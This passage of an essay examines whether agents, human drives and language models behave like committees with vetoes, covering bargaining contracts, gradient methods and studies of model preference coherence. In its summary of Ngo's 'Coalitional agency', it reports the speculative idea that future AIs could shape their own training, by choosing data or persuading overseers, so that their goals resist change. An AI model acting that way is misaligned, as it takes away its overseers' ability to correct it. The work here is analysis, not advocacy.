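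If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above that range Alice always gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does.

To take every bet of this kind, the robot must change the weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot observed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each. After the robot sees red, Alice has 0.9 and Bob has 0.1, so the robot gives Alice the cake. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. Critch proves that every efficient policy works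 this way.

At the station, suppose A and C think each season has a 60 percent chance of being dry, and B thinks the chance is 40 percent. They start with equal weights. B's weight falls to 25 percent after one dry season and to 18 percent after a second. That is below 22 percent, so the agent now clears forest without replanting it. The forest loses its protection because B was wrong about the weather. B had a reason to sign, since it thought wet seasons were more likely, and two of them would have raised its weight to 53 percent.

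Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea with a simulated agent moving around a grid for two parties with different goals. The first party believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that one in five failed. When moves always worked, the agent headed for the second party's goal at first, then turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. The second party would have given that streak a 17 percent chance. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight dropped to zero at once because that party had believed failure was impossible.

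The experiment also tracked how much the losing party, the second one, expected to get, which stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. On a committee, B would want its veto back after the second dry season, so the contract has to hold even when a member has almost no influence left.

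These bets are less attractive to an outsider than to the parties. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the chance of red. Whatever the true chance is, their expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, while splitting the cake guarantees them a total of 40. They both approve of the bet because they disagree about a fact, and their unanimity would disappear if they settled it.

Differences in patience can also shift the weights. If A values each year's results at 80 percent of the previous year's and B values them at 95 percent, an efficient plan that starts with equal weights gives B about 85 percent of the weight on decisions ten years later. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that an agent can't combine such members' objectives consistently if it values each state without regard to what came before.

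A committee whose members have different beliefs can't in general become an ordinary agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe a 1995 theorem by Mongin about two individuals who want different things but agree on how to rank at least one pair of options. If both individuals and the group satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for choice without given probabilities, and the group respects unanimity, the individuals must have identical beliefs.

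Critch still describes the robot as a single agent, but one that acts as if it didn't know whether it was in Alice's world, where Alice's goal is the right one, or in Bob's world, where Bob's is. This avoids Mongin's result because the value of an outcome depends on which world is real, and Savage's axioms don't allow that. The difference may not matter much for predictions about resources. If every member wants more computing power in every situation it considers possible, the combined agent wants it too, whatever the current weights.

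### Whether a committee has to end up with one goal

The station's vetoes are wasteful because they don't fit any single exchange rate between racks and forest. The committee refused the first proposal, which would have gained one rack for each hectare cleared. It also refused the second, which would have given up a quarter of a rack for each hectare replanted. An agent that valued a hectare at more than a rack would have replanted, and one that valued it at less than a quarter of a rack would have cleared. An agent with any value in between would have done both. The package benefits everyone because it removes this inconsistency.

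To avoid all such waste, the committee's choices taken together have to fit some set of weights, but its preferences don't have to determine those weights beforehand. If A and C have equal weights, the package fits any weight for B between 22 and 67 percent. Suppose someone then offers half a rack for clearing one more hectare. Accepting fits a weight for B below 40 percent and refusing fits a weight above 40 percent, so the committee can do either without waste.

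But the committee can't then treat the next offer as unrelated. If it refuses half a rack for one hectare and later accepts 0.3 of a rack for an identical one, it has cleared the same area for 0.2 of a rack less than if it had done the reverse, and every member is worse off. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent this, and so would Petersen's rule for choosing whole plans. Each choice therefore narrows the range of weights that the committee can act on without waste. After many similar choices, this kind of trammelling could leave it behaving as if it had a single goal.

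How far a committee converges also depends on what its members could achieve by bargaining. If they can't verify each other's values or enforce promises, some of the gains in these examples were never available, and the committee wastes nothing by going without them. Where the gains are available, members have a reason to bargain for them, but that doesn't show they will.

Greater capability would probably help with most of the obstacles. Members that can inspect each other's goals, compute the consequences of a contract and build systems to enforce it could make deals that simpler ones can't. If so, vetoes restrain an agent least when it is most able to acquire resources. The fate of the forest then depends mainly on the weight and terms that B negotiated before giving up its veto.

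## Whether minds and AI systems decide this way

We stipulated that the research station has members and that they hold vetoes. For a person or an AI system, we need evidence for three separate claims: that it has parts with aims of their own, that each part can veto a change, and that it has incomplete preferences as a whole.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, under a complete contract with fixed weights, the station still has three members, but none of them has a veto and the station's preferences have no gaps. Bewley's investor has gaps in their preferences without being made up of members.

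Predictions about resources depend most on which parts have a veto. If one part dislikes extra computing power, the others can outweigh it unless it has a veto.

### Human drives

Wentworth hypothesizes that a person's behavior approximates the choices of a committee whose members must all agree. This idea is attractive partly because people's choices often depend on their past, and a committee can represent this dependence more easily than a single utility function can.

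A drive may win because it is stronger than the others, even if they don't consent. Suppose someone who has given up smoking lights a cigarette at a party. If not smoking was the default, their concern for their health should have vetoed the cigarette. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that smoking was still the default, and that the craving had vetoed giving it up. Unless we settle the default beforehand, the hypothesis can explain the person's choice whether or not they smoke.

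A plurality of drives might also be enough to settle a choice. A person's ambition, curiosity and wish for comfort might all favor a better-paid job in another city, with only attachment to friends counting against it. The person will move if a plurality decides, but if each drive has a veto, the person will stay unless the job also offers something that satisfies the attachment to friends.

Offering more money can show whether a drive has a veto or the stronger drive wins. Suppose a job requires work on a religious day of rest, and the person's religious commitment gains nothing from money. If that commitment has a veto, no salary will be enough, but if the stronger drive wins, some salary probably will be. People treat some values as beyond price, but they trade off many others every day.

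A more modest hypothesis is that a drive can block a decision only when the drive is strong at the time and the decision closely affects what it wants. Hunger might then block an afternoon of study before lunch but not after it. A person who decided this way could refuse a gain in resources one day and accept it the next. A long plan would need the consent of whichever drives were strong along the way.

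*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several complete rankings, called priorities. In one example, a runaway trolley will hit either a thousand strangers or the person's mother, so a priority to save as many people as possible conflicts with a priority to protect family. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority strongly favors either, and the person is indifferent.

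A questionnaire that requires an answer hides the difference, because the person has to pick something in both cases. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Their model doesn't require vetoes, though. Someone forced to resolve a conflict might follow their most important priority, fall back on a bias, or answer at random.

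### Goals that bargain

The AI researcher Richard Ngo extends the idea of internal bargaining from people to AI systems in *Coalitional agency*. Ngo had previously argued that as AIs became more intelligent, they would make their goals more systematic, until they were maximizing one simple thing. Here Ngo considers how an AI's existing goals might prevent this.

The proposal treats goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. A higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic bargains with the others. Outside incentives affect how much bargaining power each goal has and how easily goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate the agent's behavior.

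Goals can't simply stay fixed, because the concepts behind them may turn out to be wrong. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who mainly wants to get their soul into heaven, but later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. A simple goal that secured its influence early might keep it as the other goals became more sophisticated.

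Some goals can have much more bargaining power than others, so this isn't a unanimity rule. If the goal of being systematic has overwhelming power, the agent ends up maximizing one thing.

Ngo raises an objection to each part of the proposal. The first is that people still dispute whether AIs understand their own situation, so the claim that an AI's goals understand theirs is even more speculative. Ngo finds the claim plausible for something as broad as a worldview, but less so for smaller parts. The second is that training might change an AI's goals without the goals' consent. Ngo replies that future AIs could influence their own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

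The last objection is that nothing obviously enforces agreements between goals, especially if a later, smarter version of the agent finds an old promise burdensome. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ngo calls the whole approach speculative and vague.

Giving every goal a say in every decision could also make an agent dysfunctional, as can happen in large organizations. One of Ngo's suggestions is to give subagents clearly separate areas of responsibility. A chess member might then have a veto over the robot's playing schedule but not over the purchase of a processor, so the robot could buy one even if the chess member expected to be worse off.

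### A neural network as a pool of members

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when members would benefit from forming a larger agent. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Lee and colleagues also describe each member as a probability distribution over outcomes. Member i gives outcome o the probability P_i(o), and its welfare if o happens is the log score, log P_i(o).

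A member therefore does best when the outcome it considers most likely happens. To treat predictions as preferences, Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about what they predict. They use the log score because developers usually train neural networks to maximize the log probability of the training data.

To combine the members, they use a weighted logarithmic pool:

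P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on are at least zero and add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1.

This kind of pool gives each member something close to a veto. Suppose two members have equal weights, and one gives an outcome a 50 percent chance while the other gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Before rescaling, the pool gives it about 0.07 percent, whereas a simple average would give it 25 percent.

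The pool multiplies each member's log score for an outcome by that member's weight and adds the results, which gives every outcome a single number. The whole agent therefore has a complete ranking with no preferential gaps, even though it has several members and each can nearly rule out an outcome.

To find out whether a member benefits from joining, Lee and colleagues calculate its welfare gap:

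Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i).

The first expression is the member's expected log score when outcomes follow the pool, minus its expected log score when they follow its own distribution. In the second expression, H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the pool differs from the member's distribution. A member gains if the pool's entropy is lower than that of its own distribution by more than the divergence. The group is unanimous if no member's gap is negative.

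Suppose two members can influence which pizza arrives. Both strongly prefer a pizza with two particular toppings, but they disagree about which topping would be better on its own.

| Distribution | Both toppings | Pepperoni only | Mushroom only | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni member alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 for that member |
| Mushroom member alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 for that member |
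| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 for each |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 for each |

In the logarithmic pool, the pepperoni member loses something because pepperoni alone becomes less likely and mushroom alone becomes more likely, but it gains more from the higher chance of getting both toppings. The same is true for the mushroom member with the toppings reversed, so both benefit from joining.

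The simple average leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging, which they call linear pooling, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. It is equivalent to choosing a member at random, according to the weights, and letting that member decide. One way to see the result is to take the weighted average of the members' welfare gaps, which works out as

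Σ β_i Δ_i = −Σ β_i β_j KL(P_j‖P_i),

where the second sum covers every pair of members. Divergences are never negative, so the average gap can't be positive. Unless the members with positive weights are all identical, at least one loses.

Two members with different distributions also can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes, even with logarithmic pooling. Suppose one member gives heads an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 60 percent. With equal weights, the pool gives heads 71 percent. Both members favor heads, so the one that started at 60 gains and the one that started at 80 loses. If they favored opposite outcomes, the pool would give each member's favorite a lower chance than that member gave it, and both would lose.

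Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size in which all members can benefit, but in other groups they can't, whatever the weights. A member made up of smaller members can gain from joining a group while one of those smaller members loses, so a drive's agreement to join doesn't guarantee that all its parts benefit.

In this model, members unanimously agree to join the whole, but they don't approve each action. Each member decides whether to join by comparing the pool with acting on its own distribution. Once the pizza members have joined, they don't vote on each order, and the pepperoni member can't refuse the mushroom pizza that arrives 4.1 percent of the time. We therefore can't infer from the model whether members would approve a later purchase of computing power.

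It also does not show that neural networks contain such members. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero chance can be split into any number of different members greater than one. They also say that the members in their model need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network.

One application of the model is the Waluigi effect, in which training a chatbot to have a good persona, "Luigi", can make an opposite persona, "Waluigi", easier to bring out. In the model, if Luigi's weight rises while the chatbot's overall behavior stays almost the same, either a persona aligned with Luigi must lose weight or an opposed persona must gain some. The argument depends on keeping the behavior almost the same, so it doesn't show that every attempt to strengthen a good persona has this effect.

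### Training that worsens no objective

Engineers can also build unanimity into the way they train a network. The mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri published a method for this in 2012, called multiple-gradient descent. It starts with each objective's gradient, g_i, which plays the same role as a member's values in the test for small changes. The method mixes the gradients using weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, and picks the weights that make the mixture as short as possible. If d is this shortest mixture, then

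g_i · d ≥ d · d for every objective i.

Let d be the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If d isn't zero, a small enough step in its direction improves every objective. If some objective didn't improve, giving its gradient slightly more weight would make the average shorter, but d is already the shortest. The step therefore passes the same local test as a change that no committee member would veto.

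Suppose a network with two adjustable numbers is learning to write code and to translate. Raising the first number by a unit improves coding by 4 and worsens translation by 1. Raising the second improves both by 1. The gradients are (4, 1) for coding and (−1, 1) for translation. The shortest weighted average of the two has weights of 0.2 on coding and 0.8 on translation, and its direction is (0, 1).

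| Training method | Direction | Effect on coding | Effect on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum of the scores | (3, 2) | +14 | −1 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |

The effects are rates of change, so the effect of an actual training step would be a small fraction of this size. Training on the sum raises the total much faster but makes translation worse. Multiple-gradient descent does not change the first number because any change would help one objective and harm the other.

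If the second number no longer mattered, the gradients would become (4, 0) and (−1, 0). Their shortest mixture would be zero, so multiple-gradient descent would stop. Training on the sum would keep improving coding by 4 for every 1 that translation lost. Training on the sum is like a complete contract between the objectives, because it fixes their exchange rate in advance.

Engineers use multiple-gradient descent mainly for multi-task learning, where one network learns several jobs at once, such as recognizing objects in an image and estimating their distance. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they more often combine their goals into a single reward.

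The vetoes in this method block changes to the network's internal numbers during training, not the finished network's actions. A network trained this way could have a complete ranking of outcomes and no members. If a robot's designers trained it on chess and checkers by this method, the robot would not necessarily have a separate drive for each game that could veto its decision when someone later offered it a processor.

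### How complete are language models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to allow for any bias towards one position.

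Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as a form of completeness. They also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. A single utility function described larger models' choices better than those of smaller models.

This is evidence against circular preferences, but only weak evidence about whether models have gaps in their preferences. A model with no preference between two outcomes still had to name one, and it might consistently pick the same one because of a quirk in the wording. The pizza committee would also name a topping if forced to choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

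Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure completeness directly, but they define it unusually, as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that always answered "A" or "B" by tossing a coin would get a perfect score.

The answers change when models don't have to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

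Mahajan and colleagues also compared these answers with choices the models made in detailed dilemmas. When models had to choose in both settings, the two rankings of values often disagreed. The rankings agreed more closely when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that the forced answers had included arbitrary picks as well as real priorities.

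However, a neutral answer may not indicate a gap. Taken literally, "equal" means indifference, and "depends" may mean only that the question left out relevant facts. To distinguish these cases from a gap, we can slightly improve one option and ask again.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test close to this one. They took 100 statements, most of them from Mazeika and colleagues' list or adapted from it, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had a model choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often it chose that version. They argued that a model with coherent preferences should never choose a version less often than a less attractive version of the same statement.

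On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5 percent of the resulting curves never dipped as the option improved. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a model without the usual later training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same statement, the models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time.

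Many of the failures may have been small, since a single dip anywhere in a curve counted as a failure, and most curves stayed close to a steadily rising one. Turning reasoning on raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model tested, and the smallest model's score rose from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found with their own measures.

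Ajayi and colleagues interpret the dips as intransitive preferences, in which a model chooses A over B and prefers an improved A to A, but chooses B over the improved A. Preferential gaps could produce the same pattern, because a model with no preference between B and either version of A can pick A the first time and B the second without going against any preference. Random error or sensitivity to wording could also produce it.

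A flat curve is ambiguous too. The model may have a gap that the improvements don't close, or it may prefer one side too strongly for the improvements to matter. Ajayi and colleagues improved the options without letting the models decline to choose, and Mahajan and colleagues did the reverse. A better test would improve the options and also let the models decline. It could also give the model each option in turn and offer to swap it for the other, to see whether the model keeps what it has, as the pizza committee does.

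### One ranking or several

Inconsistent answers might come from several consistent rankings within one model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks. Two tasks required judgment, such as choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, and two were factual, such as choosing which of two cities had more people. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

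They then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. In most cases, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as a single noisy ranking did. On the runaway car, the number of rankings needed ranged from about one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but they claim only that it behaves as if it had several rankings. The distinction matters in their factual tasks, where they needed one ranking with Denver 41st and two others with Denver third to describe DeepSeek's answers about city populations. These rankings probably reflect confused beliefs about Denver rather than members with different aims.

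Even if each ranking did belong to a member, the members wouldn't have vetoes, because one member would decide each answer, as in the linear pool. Suppose one ranking in ten opposed extra computing power. A model that drew a ranking at random each time would turn down an offer of computing power about one time in ten, while a committee in which each ranking had a veto would turn it down every time.

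Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for several rankings. They asked five models which of two violations of moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. Of the 60 sets, 60 percent fitted a single ranking, in the weak sense that the model leaned towards the answer the ranking predicted on every pair. Only 22 percent fitted any mixture of rankings.

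The two findings are compatible, because several rankings can predict a model's choices better than one and still not describe them correctly. Any mixture of the kind that Chawla and colleagues fitted would pass Wasson and colleagues' test for mixtures. Most of the 60 sets failed that test, so such a mixture cannot explain them. But the studies used different models and questions, and Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first.

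They also found that averaging can make a model's choices look more orderly than they are. When they combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Yet at each level of severity, reversing the order of the options usually changed a model's ranking or its violations of a ranking. Someone who saw only the averages could conclude that a model had stable values, and might then look inside it for committee members corresponding to those values.

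### Conflicting aims without gaps

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents designed as optimizers can't treat any two options as incommensurable, and that no study had shown language models treating options this way. A language model can consider conflicting aims and say that a choice is hard, but this doesn't show that it treats the options as incommensurable. Suppose an agent follows two principles, to get as many apples as possible and to get as many oranges as possible. The first principle favors three apples and four oranges over one apple and seven oranges, while the second favors the reverse. The agent may still have an exchange rate between the fruits, and so a complete ranking of the options.

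Models also have trouble recognizing gaps in other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models someone's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, the models nearly always answered anyway, choosing the bundle with the best single item even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. An AI applying the unanimity rule for a group could make the same mistake and approve a change that a member would have vetoed.

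However, developers can try to create gaps deliberately, as Cullen and colleagues did between lives of different lengths. Thorstad reports that their agents, trained in simple grid worlds, learned to choose almost evenly between shorter and longer lives. That pattern came from the reward the researchers designed, not from members with vetoes.
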